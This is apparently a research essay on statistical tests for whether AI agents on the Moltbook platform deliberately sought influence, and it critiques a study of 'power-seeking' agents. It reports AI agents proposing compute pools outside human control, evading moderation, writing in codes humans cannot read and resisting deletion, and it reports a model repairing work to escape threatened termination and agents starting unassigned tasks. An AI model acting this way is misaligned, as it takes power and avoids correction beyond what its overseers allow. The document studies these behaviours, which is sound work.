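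Rewiring that preserves each agent's number of links can't show whether an agent has more followers or commenters than expected by chance. An agent with 1,000 commenters has 1,000 in every rewired network, so its z-score is 0/0, which is undefined. The top 10% of agents also receive the same share of links in every rewired network. Rewiring can test scores that depend on more than the number of links, such as PageRank and betweenness. For example, it could show whether FinallyOffline's betweenness on Moltbook is higher than its very large number of outgoing links alone would produce.

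### Estimating how links attract links

A growth null takes four steps:

1. Record when each agent arrived and when each link formed.
2. Estimate how an agent's chance of gaining a link depends on the links it already has.
3. Simulate the network many times with the real arrival order and the estimated rule, treating all agents as otherwise identical.
4. Compare the real agent with simulated agents that arrived at the same point.

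In *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, Jeong, Néda and Barabási describe a simple way to do the second step. They record how many links each point has at the start of a short period, then count the new links it gains. Suppose 900 agents have 10 followers each on Monday and 100 agents have 40 each. By Sunday the first group has gained 450 followers, an average of 0.5 per agent, and the second has gained 200, an average of 2. Agents with four times as many followers gained four times as many new ones, which is plain preferential attachment. If the second group had gained only 100, an average of 1, agents with four times as many followers would have gained only twice as many new ones. The chance of gaining a new follower would then be proportional to k^0.5 instead of k, where k is the number of followers an agent already has.

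The period has to be short because the number of competing agents changes. An agent with ten followers gets a much larger share of new links among 100 agents than among 10,000, so combining data from both periods would distort the estimate. The estimate is also noisy at high link counts because few agents have that many links. Jeong and colleagues reduce the noise by summing the rates from zero to k links. If the rate is proportional to k^α, this sum grows as k^(α + 1).

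They found an α of 0.95 for citations and 1.05 for the Internet, but about 0.8 for film actors who appeared together and scientists who wrote papers together. A researcher studying agents therefore shouldn't assume that α is 1.

Later methods need fewer assumptions. *PAFit* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2015) estimates a separate rate for each number of links, without assuming that the rate follows a power of k, and it did better than Jeong's method in simulations. *Choosing to Grow a Graph* (2018) treats each new link as a choice among candidates and estimates how each feature of a candidate changes its odds of being chosen. One formula can then include popularity, age and similarity, much like the one Papachristou and Yuan fitted to language models' choices. In a citation network, the 2018 study found evidence of linear preferential attachment once it accounted for each paper's age.

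The time resolution of the data can also affect which null model fits best. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* analyses physics citations, where one kind of curve best described the attachment rate at the finest time resolution and another kind did when the data were grouped by year.

A researcher should also leave the agent under study out of the estimate. If it is the only agent with 10,000 followers, the estimated growth rate at 10,000 is that agent's own, and the null model will reproduce its rise however unusual it was.

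A growth null requires dated links. *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) points out that most studies have only a single snapshot of a network, so they can't check whether preferential attachment took place. On Moltbook, dated links are available for comments but not for follows, so a growth null is possible for the number of distinct commenters but not for followers.

Even a good estimate of popularity's effect doesn't show that agents prefer popular accounts. *Local network growth* (2026) explains that newcomers who only explore the network near where they start produce a similar pattern. A null model can still include the effect of popularity without settling where it comes from.

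### Forty followers, early and late

In Price's model of growth, the simulation is unnecessary because Newman derived the exact distribution for a large network. Each newcomer follows m agents, chosen in proportion to their followers plus a constant a. For an agent that arrived at step s, the chance of having k followers at step t is

P(k) = Γ(k + a)/(Γ(a) × k!) × q^a × (1 − q)^k, where q = (s/t)^(m/(m + a))

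Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a negative binomial distribution with mean a(1 − q)/q and standard deviation √(a(1 − q))/q. When a is a whole number, it describes the number of failures before the a-th success if each attempt succeeds with probability q.

With m = a = 5 and 10,000 agents, an agent from step 100 has q = √(100/10,000) = 0.1. Its mean follower count is 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45. The last column of the table gives the smallest follower count that an agent has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching.

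| Arrival | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of 40 or more | Followers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 45 | 21 | 55% | 139 |
| Step 1,000 | 11 | 5.8 | 0.04% | 38 |
| Step 5,000 | 2.1 | 1.7 | About 2 in 10¹⁷ | 11 |

Forty followers is slightly below average for the agent from step 100 but 22 standard deviations above the mean for the agent from step 5,000. Luck within this model is therefore not a plausible explanation for the later agent's count. The cause could still be anything the model omits, such as better posts or a place at the top of the feed.

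Using the distribution itself is safer than using the number of standard deviations, because the distribution is lopsided. About 1 in 120 agents from step 5,000 are more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with only 1 in 740 in a bell curve.

The growth null also helps interpret the large gap in upvotes that Price and colleagues found between the first and last quarters of arrivals on Moltbook. In the model with m = a = 5, the first quarter would average 42 times as many followers as the last. Even if newcomers chose whom to follow at random, the ratio would be 17. The model's constants are only illustrative, but a large ratio is weak evidence of a popularity effect.

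### Comparing agents of the same age directly

A researcher who doesn't trust any growth model can compare each agent with others that arrived at about the same time. Newman did this for papers on network theory, measuring how many standard deviations each paper's citation count was above the average for papers published around the same date.

Newman (2013), in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, followed up after five years on the papers that had scored highest relative to others of the same age. Among the top 50 with at least five citations in 2008, the typical paper had 5.24 times as many by 2013. The figure was 2.23 for randomly drawn control groups with the same total number of citations, and 2.48 for the 50 most cited papers in 2008. Being ahead of papers of the same age therefore predicted later growth much better than being highly cited.

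The paper also reports that its top 50 gained 15 times as many citations as the control groups, but the growth ratios are a fairer comparison. The 15-fold figure overstates the method's success because Newman matched the groups on total citations, not paper by paper. A few famous papers can supply most of a group's total, so the typical control paper probably started with far fewer citations than the typical paper in the top 50.

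Very small counts can be misleading too. Three papers from 2008 had a single citation each and scored more than six standard deviations above average, because hardly any paper that new had been cited. Newman left such papers out. A Moltbook agent that gains two followers in its first hour could look just as extraordinary, so a minimum count would be sensible there too.

### Holding activity fixed

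The growth null treats an agent that posts fifty times a day like one that posted once and left. Activity varies widely on Moltbook, where 46% of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data posted or commented exactly once and 7% did so more than 20 times.

An activity null keeps every agent's posts and their dates but replaces each post's comment count with that of a random post another agent published on the same day in the same submolt. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of expected totals for each agent. Suppose an agent wrote 50 posts and received 500 comments. If similar posts average nine comments, the expected total is 450 and the agent is probably ordinary. If they average two, the expected total is 100, and activity explains only a fifth of the agent's comments.

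An agent might try to gain influence by posting a lot. Holding activity fixed would then remove the behaviour of interest, so a study should report the result with and without this adjustment.

### Holding the feed fixed

A post can't get comments from agents that never see it. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that some posts stayed at the top of Moltbook's "Hot" feed for over 17 days, although the site's published code should have replaced them with newer ones. The site encouraged agents to check in every 30 minutes, and they kept fetching the same top posts. New posts dropped off the list of newest posts within about ten minutes, sometimes in less than one.

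Suppose 1,000 agents check in every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, and look at both lists. A new post that is visible for ten minutes gets about 333 views. A post that stays at the top for 17 days gets 816 views from each agent, or 816,000 in total. If one view in a thousand leads to a comment, the top post gets about 816 comments and the new one probably gets none, even if the posts are equally good. The top post would get about 2,450 times as many views however often the agents checked in.

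Comment counts are also inflated by agents that comment on the same post repeatedly. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded 2,489 direct comments on eudaemon_0's most discussed post, from only 895 agents. Upvotes don't have this problem, because a second upvote from the same agent cancels the first. Spam inflates comment counts too. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that about half of the comments in their dataset were on less than 1% of posts, which spam bots had flooded. Counting distinct commenters is therefore better than counting comments.

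A feed null model keeps the record of which posts were visible at each moment. It randomly assigns each comment to one of the posts the commenter could have seen, giving more weight to posts higher in the feed, and then counts each agent's commenters. If an agent has far more commenters than in these simulations, the position of its posts in the feed alone does not explain the difference.

In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) built such a model for a different setting. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis, and used the wikis to leave one another questions and answers. An agent could find pages through a list of recent edits or by guessing their names. The study covers 1,201 usernames, which correspond roughly to agents.

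In the model, each simulated agent edits as many pages as a real one did. For each new page, it creates one with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks a random line from the last 100 edits. The model has no preference for popular pages, yet a few pages attract many agents:

| Share of pages with at least | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents | 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiki | 21% | 9.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
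| Model | 19% | 8.4% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

Each edit puts a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent is likely to see it. De Marzo and colleagues also separated the effect of visibility from that of popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past editors, a page that filled ten lines of the list was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one line. Among pages with similar visibility, having a few past editors roughly doubled a page's chance of being chosen, but having more, up to fifty, made no further difference.

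The close match doesn't prove that agents chose at random, because groups of them received the same task at about the same time. If 30% of the agents at work had a question about one data source, about 30% of recent edits would be on its pages, and about 30% of newcomers would go there too. The model would fit just as well if every agent had looked for the page about its own task. Comparing agents that saw the same list but had different tasks would help show whether they chose at random or by task.

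The available records of Moltbook's feed are sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues saved snapshots twice a day, which is enough to follow a post that stays at the top for days but would miss nearly all posts that were visible for only ten minutes.

Visibility may also depend on who wrote a post. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text in custom feeds on Bluesky. In a third of the matched sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts the feed had shown before tended to get more exposure. New authors were 27 percentage points less likely to appear, even among copies published within 30 minutes of each other. Better writing can't explain these differences, although the authors may have differed in other ways.

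A feed null takes a post's position in the feed as given, so if an agent's owner used fake accounts to vote a post to the top, everything that follows looks normal. A feed null should therefore be used alongside a growth null, which doesn't take the agent's place in the feed as given.

### Why fitness can explain anything

The late agent with 40 followers may simply have been better at attracting them. In the fitness version of the model, its chance of gaining a follower is multiplied by a number η, which is 1 for an ordinary agent. With m = a = 5, its expected follower count is

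k = 5 × [(t/s)^(η/2) − 1]

For an agent that arrived at step 5,000 of 10,000, a fitness of 6.3 gives exactly 40 followers. If the agent had gained 400 followers, a fitness of 12.7 would have fitted equally well. If a researcher can choose a separate fitness for every agent after seeing the results, no follower count can contradict the model.

Fitness still contributes to growth. In *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016) estimated the effects of preferential attachment and fitness in a network of Facebook wall posts and found that fitness mattered more. A null model that omits fitness would make many agents look suspicious when they are merely appealing.

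Fitness can be tested by estimating it from one period and using the estimate to predict the next. If the late agent has a constant fitness of 6.3, it should have about 400 followers by step 20,000, compared with about 59 if it is an ordinary agent that had a lucky start. A count near 400 would support constant fitness, while a much higher one would suggest that something had changed, perhaps the agent's instructions, its language model or its place in the feed.

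Newman ran a test of this kind when he returned to the citation data after five years. The high-scoring papers had kept gaining citations faster than others, which would be unlikely if their early lead had been pure luck.

### A power law doesn't identify the cause

Many studies fit a power law to the whole distribution of links instead of testing individual agents. In the standard method, by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, a researcher estimates the exponent and the value above which the law is supposed to hold, then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law. The p-value is the share of these data sets that fit the law worse than the real data do, so a low p-value means that the power law describes the data poorly.

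Mukherjee and colleagues fitted power laws to three Moltbook networks and got exponents between 1.95 and 2.83, within the usual range for preferential attachment. But the p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02, so nearly all the artificial data sets fitted a power law better than the real ones did. They sensibly describe the networks as heavy-tailed (a few agents have very many links) and advise caution about calling them power laws.

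The answer can also depend on the period studied. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the number of comments per post was consistent with a power law during Moltbook's launch, but a log-normal distribution fitted better over eight months.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish the cause, because the wiki model produces a heavy tail without any preference for popular pages, and preferential attachment doesn't always produce a power law. The fit, like the Gini coefficient, would also stay the same if the most and least followed agents swapped places.

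### Testing thousands of agents

Suppose a researcher tests all 15,083 accounts in Price and colleagues' data and flags every agent whose follower count is so high that a count at least that high would occur by chance at most once in a thousand cases. Even if the null is right for every agent, about 15 will be flagged (15,083 × 0.001). The number will be somewhat lower if follower counts are small, because they are whole numbers. In the growth model, for example, an agent from step 5,000 with 10 followers just misses the threshold, and only about 1 in 1,900 such agents have 11 or more.

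A case study of any one of these 15 agents would look convincing. The agent would have risen unusually fast, and a search through its posts would probably turn up something that looks like a strategy.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each agent would have to pass a threshold of 0.05/15,083, or about 0.0000033. Testing at that threshold with simulations alone takes more than 300,000 runs, because 1,000 runs can't establish a probability below about one in a thousand. The late agent with 40 followers would pass easily, but many smaller effects would not.

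A less strict approach is to accept some false alarms and estimate their share. If the researcher flags 60 agents and expects 15 by chance, about a quarter of the flagged agents are probably ordinary. This may be good enough for choosing which agents to investigate, but it isn't enough to accuse any one of them.

Researchers often start with the most followed agent because it has already caught their attention. They should then compare it with the most followed agent in each simulated network, since one agent can come out ahead by chance even when all the agents are identical. Trying several measures makes a chance finding more likely. An agent may stand out in betweenness but be ordinary in followers, karma and PageRank, and a study that reports only the betweenness result omits the three measures that showed nothing unusual.

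If 2,000 of the 15,083 accounts pass a threshold that should flag only 15, the null model is probably wrong for the whole population. It may leave out differences in activity or fitness, for example. The researcher should fix the model before drawing conclusions about any single agent.

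## When is a rise in influence evidence that an agent sought it?

A big rise in influence is evidence that an agent sought it only if agents that seek influence have big rises more often than other agents. Suppose 200 of 10,000 agents seek followers, and seeking triples the chance of a big rise from 1% to 3%. About 6 seekers and 98 other agents would then have a big rise, so seeing one increases the probability that an agent is a seeker from 2% to only about 6%.

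PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* makes a much stronger claim, based on the site's first few days. PropensityLabs, which tests AI models for dangerous tendencies, had Google's Gemini judge the 1,000 most upvoted posts. It defined power-seeking as trying to gain or keep influence in ways that an AI system's designers did not intend, and counted only attempts to gain influence on Moltbook itself. Gemini flagged 93 posts:

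| Category | Posts | What counts, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance capture | 55 | Proposing rules that give agents more authority |
| Resource seeking | 16 | Seeking moderator rights or ways to gain karma |
| Autonomy seeking | 8 | Trying to get around moderation or human oversight |
| Self-preservation | 7 | Making an account harder to ban or delete |
| Concealment | 7 | Writing in codes that humans can't read |

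The 65 authors of these posts were 0.52% of all authors but had received 64.3% of all upvotes.

The claim has some support. Even within the top 1,000 posts, flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes and twice as many comments as the rest. One agent, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, and they read like open recruitment. In them, it invited agents to join its "Coalition", promoted its own submolt and proposed a pool of computing resources outside human control. At least one agent that asked for influence also had it, since Senator_Tommy ranked near the top of Moltbook's early comment networks.

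Such agents may only be playing a role, but Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* argues that this makes no difference if the effects are real, since an AI that pretends to write a working program has written one. Similarly, an agent that pretends to recruit followers and gets them has recruited them. But the argument applies only where there are effects, and the *moltbook data repository* warns that models made up many, possibly most, of the stories on the site, so a post announcing a resource pool doesn't show that the pool exists.

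### Judging only the winners

Gemini flagged 9.3% of the top 1,000 posts as power-seeking, but PropensityLabs didn't have it judge the rest, so the data can't show whether power-seeking posts succeed more often than others. If Gemini flagged 9.3% of the remaining posts too, power-seeking would have no connection with success. A rate of 2% would mean power-seeking posts succeed much more often than others, and a rate of 20% would mean they succeed less often.

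Posts about influence may well have been common across the site. *About half of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement* (2026) analyzed 1,000 of the 16,844 posts collected on 31 January for 48 traits. Desire for self-improvement was the most common, appearing in 52.5% of posts, and the traits ranked 11th to 20th were mostly about social influence. These figures can't supply the missing rate, because the traits differ from PropensityLabs' categories and the analysis did not control for jokes. Running PropensityLabs' own judge on a random sample of posts would provide that rate.

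Comparing votes within the top 1,000 posts doesn't help much either. Suppose 2% of ordinary posts get more than 500 votes, 1% get more than 1,000 and 0.5% get more than 2,000. If power-seeking doubled a post's votes, 2% of power-seeking posts would get more than 1,000 and 1% would get more than 2,000. In both groups, half of the posts that pass a cutoff of 1,000 votes would also pass 2,000, so comparing only those posts would not reveal the benefit. It would appear in the share of each group's posts that pass the cutoff, which PropensityLabs did not measure.

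The 64.3% also depends heavily on a few accounts. In another early crawl, described in *moltbook participation inequality* (2026), the top two of 24,144 authors had 44% of all upvotes, and the top three had about 59%. Two of these three accounts, Shellraiser and MoltReg, apparently belonged to the platform or its staff. If votes in PropensityLabs' data were distributed similarly, no group of 65 authors could have reached 64.3% without at least one of these three.

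All of an author's upvotes counted if even one of their posts was flagged. If the 1.5 is a ratio of averages, the flagged posts had only about 13% of the upvotes in the top 1,000, so at least 79% of the upvotes behind the 64.3% went to posts that Gemini had not flagged. Senator_Tommy wrote about 21 of the 93 flagged posts, which leaves 72 for the other 64 authors, so at least 56 of them had only one flagged post.

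PropensityLabs reports no human check of these flags. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a later study of AI system administrators, human reviewers rejected 11 of 51 flags from another Gemini judge. If the same share of the Moltbook flags were wrong, about 20 of the 93 posts would drop out.

### Drawing another 65 authors

A fairer test would compare the 65 authors with other authors from the same 1,000 posts. Suppose a site has 1,000 authors, of whom six have 50, 20, 10, 8, 7 and 5 upvotes and the rest have none. A judge flags the authors with 50 and 7, who are 0.2% of all authors and hold 57% of the upvotes. A judge that flagged two of the six at random would pick a pair with at least that share 27% of the time, because 4 of the 15 possible pairs have it.

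For Moltbook, the comparison would take four steps:

1. Record each flagged author's arrival date and its number of posts, both in total and in the top 1,000.
2. For each one, draw a random author from the top 1,000 posts with a similar arrival date and similar numbers of posts. Flagged authors stay in the draw.
3. Calculate the new group's share of all upvotes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the share reaches 64.3%.

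Agents need to be matched on when they arrived, because early agents received far more votes, and on how many posts they wrote, because agents who post more have more chances to be flagged. If Gemini flagged 9.3% of posts at random, an agent with one post in the sample would have a 9.3% chance of at least one flag, while an agent with ten would have a 62% chance.

The result could still favour PropensityLabs. If the top 1,000 posts had 500 authors, an unmatched random group of 65 would hold only 13% of those authors' votes on average, although a group that included one very highly voted account could hold far more. PropensityLabs invited feedback in a forum post, *moltbook as a setting to analyze power seeking behaviour*, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

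The vote counts would need cleaning before they could be used as evidence. *Agents in the Wild* lists four posts with between 585,886 and 730,718 upvotes, though its data set has only 27,269 agents. One agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Anyone could have used it on any post, so an inflated count doesn't show that the post's author wanted votes.

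Such counts can also distort averages. *Agents in the Wild* reports that posts classified as attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. The paper's averages imply about 5,600 attack posts. One of them, which urged agents to break free from humans, had a score of 719,000. Without it, the average for attack posts would fall to about 181.

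### What else could connect seeking and success

If the 65 authors did hold more votes than matched groups, the obvious explanation would be that seeking influence brings votes. Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* describes a post in which the agent SelfOrigin predicted that the post would get many upvotes and reach the top of the general forum, and apologised for tricking agents into voting for it. The post received 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes. The votes clearly followed a request for them, but nobody has counted the similar posts that failed.

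Success might instead change what agents write. An agent that becomes popular for its jokes may get hundreds of comments asking for its opinion and start proposing rules for the site. The evidence that this happens generally is weak. Feng and colleagues reported such an effect, but Li and colleagues did not find it in a better-controlled test. A few very popular agents could still be exceptions. Dated vote counts would help by showing whether an agent rose before its first flagged post, in which case that post can't have caused the rise.

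A third possibility is that the owner causes both. Someone who writes an ambitious character for an agent may also join early, advertise the agent elsewhere and keep it running. *When Agents Talk* explains that owners' configuration files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so harmful activity need not reflect the agent's own intent. One agent in the study by Lai and colleagues said of its arrangement with its owner, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". Li also points out that anyone with an agent's API key could post in its name, so an owner could write the posts directly.

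PropensityLabs' definition covers only influence that the designers did not intend. If an owner counts as a designer, an agent that builds a coalition because its owner told it to is not power-seeking under that definition.

PropensityLabs' *Humans on Moltbook* estimated whether a human or an AI wrote each of 1,000 posts by combining a language model's judgement of the style with statistics such as variation in sentence length. Humans had probably written two thirds of the posts, including 54 of the 93 flagged as power-seeking. PropensityLabs still concluded that AI posts were 1.43 times as likely as human posts to be power-seeking.

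That conclusion may depend on one agent, Senator_Tommy, which PropensityLabs considers most likely an AI. Judging by the figures, Gemini flagged 39 of about 333 AI posts (12%) and 54 of about 667 human posts (8%). If all 21 of Senator_Tommy's flagged posts are among the 39, the rate for the remaining AI posts is about 6%, lower than the rate for humans.

The follow-up also found that AI wrote 52% of the comments on flagged posts and under 40% of those on other posts. This suggests that agents were more drawn to flagged posts than humans were, but PropensityLabs had no data on who upvoted them. PropensityLabs acknowledges that people may have posted text written by AI and that owners may have told their agents to seek power. Its test for imitation found no sign that agents exposed to power-seeking posts began to copy them.

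### A study that could identify seeking

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers should first publish a prediction, for example that agents told to gain followers will have at least 20% more followers after four weeks than agents without that goal, so that they can't choose the most impressive measure afterwards. The choice of measure can change how concentrated influence appears. In PropensityLabs' data, the same 65 authors held 64.3% of upvotes but only 11.9% of comments.

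The next step is to assign goals at random. Researchers tell some agents to gain followers and give others the same model, schedule and arrival times but no instruction about followers. Owners' choices and early arrival then can't explain a difference between the groups, so comparing them shows whether seeking followers works. The second group also shows what agents do when nobody has asked them to seek followers.

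In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) showed that researchers can control agents' instructions on Moltbook itself. For a week, they ran a control agent and 12 others that each differed from it in personality file, language model or operating rules. The personality file had the largest effect. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, one told to explain things averaged 261, and the control averaged 92.

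This design has only one agent per setting, which would be too few for follower counts because they depend much more on luck. In the earlier growth model, identical agents that arrived at step 100 averaged 45 followers, with a standard deviation of 21. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two such groups would require roughly 85 agents per group, even if the agents' results were independent.

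Results for agents in a single community wouldn't be independent, because the agents compete for the same readers and one early favourite can affect everyone else. Researchers should therefore run several separate communities and treat each as one observation. Usman and Williamson make the same point about their simulated feeds, and they compared whole runs in pairs instead of treating every generated post as a separate sample. If the agents told to gain followers did better in all eight communities of an experiment, the chance of that happening by luck alone would be 1 in 256.

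Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, offer a good model for this part. They repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models and 48 new songs, which agents judged by title and lyrics. For each model, they ran 17 separate worlds:

| Worlds per model | Agents in each | Recommendation counts | Order of songs |
|---|---|---|---|
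| 1 | 1,440 | Hidden | Random |
| 8 | 720 | Visible | Random |
| 8 | 720 | Visible | Most recommended first |

When the counts were visible, different songs became popular in different worlds. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the world without counts did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when songs were in random order and for all 13 when they were sorted. Songs have no goals, so a study of agents has to rule out the same process before concluding that an agent sought its rise in influence.

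Researchers could test whether popularity itself adds to an agent's influence by hiding follower counts in some communities. If agents that were told to gain followers come out ahead only where counts are visible, popularity is amplifying a small initial advantage. Chupilkin gave research papers random head starts and showed how strong that effect can be. In other communities, researchers could hide an agent's count only from the agent itself. If agents start writing about leadership only when they can see their own count rising, success is changing what they write.

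Researchers should compare each agent's rise in influence with a growth null, a model of how much influence agents of that age ordinarily gain. This rules out ordinary rises, but an agent can also exceed the null by being useful or funny, without seeking influence.

The last step is to check the action logs for sacrifices or extra effort made to gain followers. An agent might neglect its assigned task to comment on hundreds of popular posts, use up its limited number of posts asking for votes, or register extra accounts. Such behavior rules out the explanation that its audience was a by-product of ordinary work. A further test is to place agents in a community where nobody can follow them. If they comment on just as many posts there, they probably aren't commenting to gain followers.

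*SysAdmin* shows why removing the benefit matters. Azarm and colleagues had seven models carry out routine tasks on a Linux computer and recorded every command with the model's stated reason. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair earlier tasks, writing that it needed to get its pass rate above 70%. It made these repairs much more often when the instructions threatened to terminate it below that rate, which is good evidence that the threat was its reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started tasks that nobody had assigned yet. Azarm and colleagues think it had misread a visible list of upcoming tasks as permission to continue, although it looked like an agent expanding its role.

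### Agents told to be strategic

Experiments in which every agent receives strategic instructions can't show how often agents seek influence on their own. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 18 agents divided up work over 30 rounds, and each could suggest work plans to others. An agent had high authority if the others' final choices closely matched its suggestions. Agents that made more suggestions had much more authority. Each additional standard deviation in suggestions went with 0.82 standard deviations more authority when all agents had the same skills, and 0.78 when their skills differed. The complexity of agents' speeches and their accumulated wealth made no clear difference to their authority.

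But the planning prompt for each round described every agent as "a strategic social agent" and asked which agents it would target and how, so the agents didn't have to come up with the idea of influencing others. Part of the result is also built into the measure, because an agent that makes no suggestions to others has an authority of zero by definition.

The software surrounding the model affected how much agents tried to direct one another. When Ji and colleagues removed the parts that made agents assess others' emotions, morals and social ties, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 made 86% of their plans for themselves, up from 56%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share rose only from 34% to 38%.

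*SysAdmin* shows that a model's success at seeking power on request is a poor guide to how often it will do so unasked. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and resist termination, their judge flagged all 40 runs. Without such instructions, the corrected rate of power-seeking was 5.6% of tasks for the same model and between 0% and 1.5% for the other six models. Managing a computer differs from posting on a forum, so these rates can't be applied to Moltbook.

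### Seeking that follower counts miss

An agent can also seek influence and fail. PropensityLabs' sample excludes such agents, because a post that asks for upvotes and gets none never reaches the top 1,000. Failure is common on Moltbook, where 53.9% of posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had no upvotes. A study of influence-seeking therefore has to count attempts, including those by agents with no audience.

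Other agents may seek influence through only a few links. An agent that persuades one moderator to pin its posts gains at most one follower, but thousands of agents may then read them. PageRank could detect this link if the moderator was highly ranked and followed the agent, but not if they made the arrangement in private messages. Researchers could look for such arrangements by recording who gains moderator rights, whose posts get pinned and, as Ji and colleagues did, whose suggestions others adopt.

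A judge can also miss influence-seeking, especially if an agent hides it. Azarm and colleagues checked a random 51 of the 2,749 tasks their judge had not flagged, then some others, and found no missed cases. Finding none in 51 is compatible with a miss rate as high as almost 6%. That would be about 157 tasks, nearly four times the 40 cases that the reviewers confirmed. The additional checks lower that limit, but the size of the reduction is unknown because their number is unstated.

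A small study may not include any agents that seek influence. If 1% of agents seek influence without instructions, a study of 100 agents has a 37% chance of including none of them.
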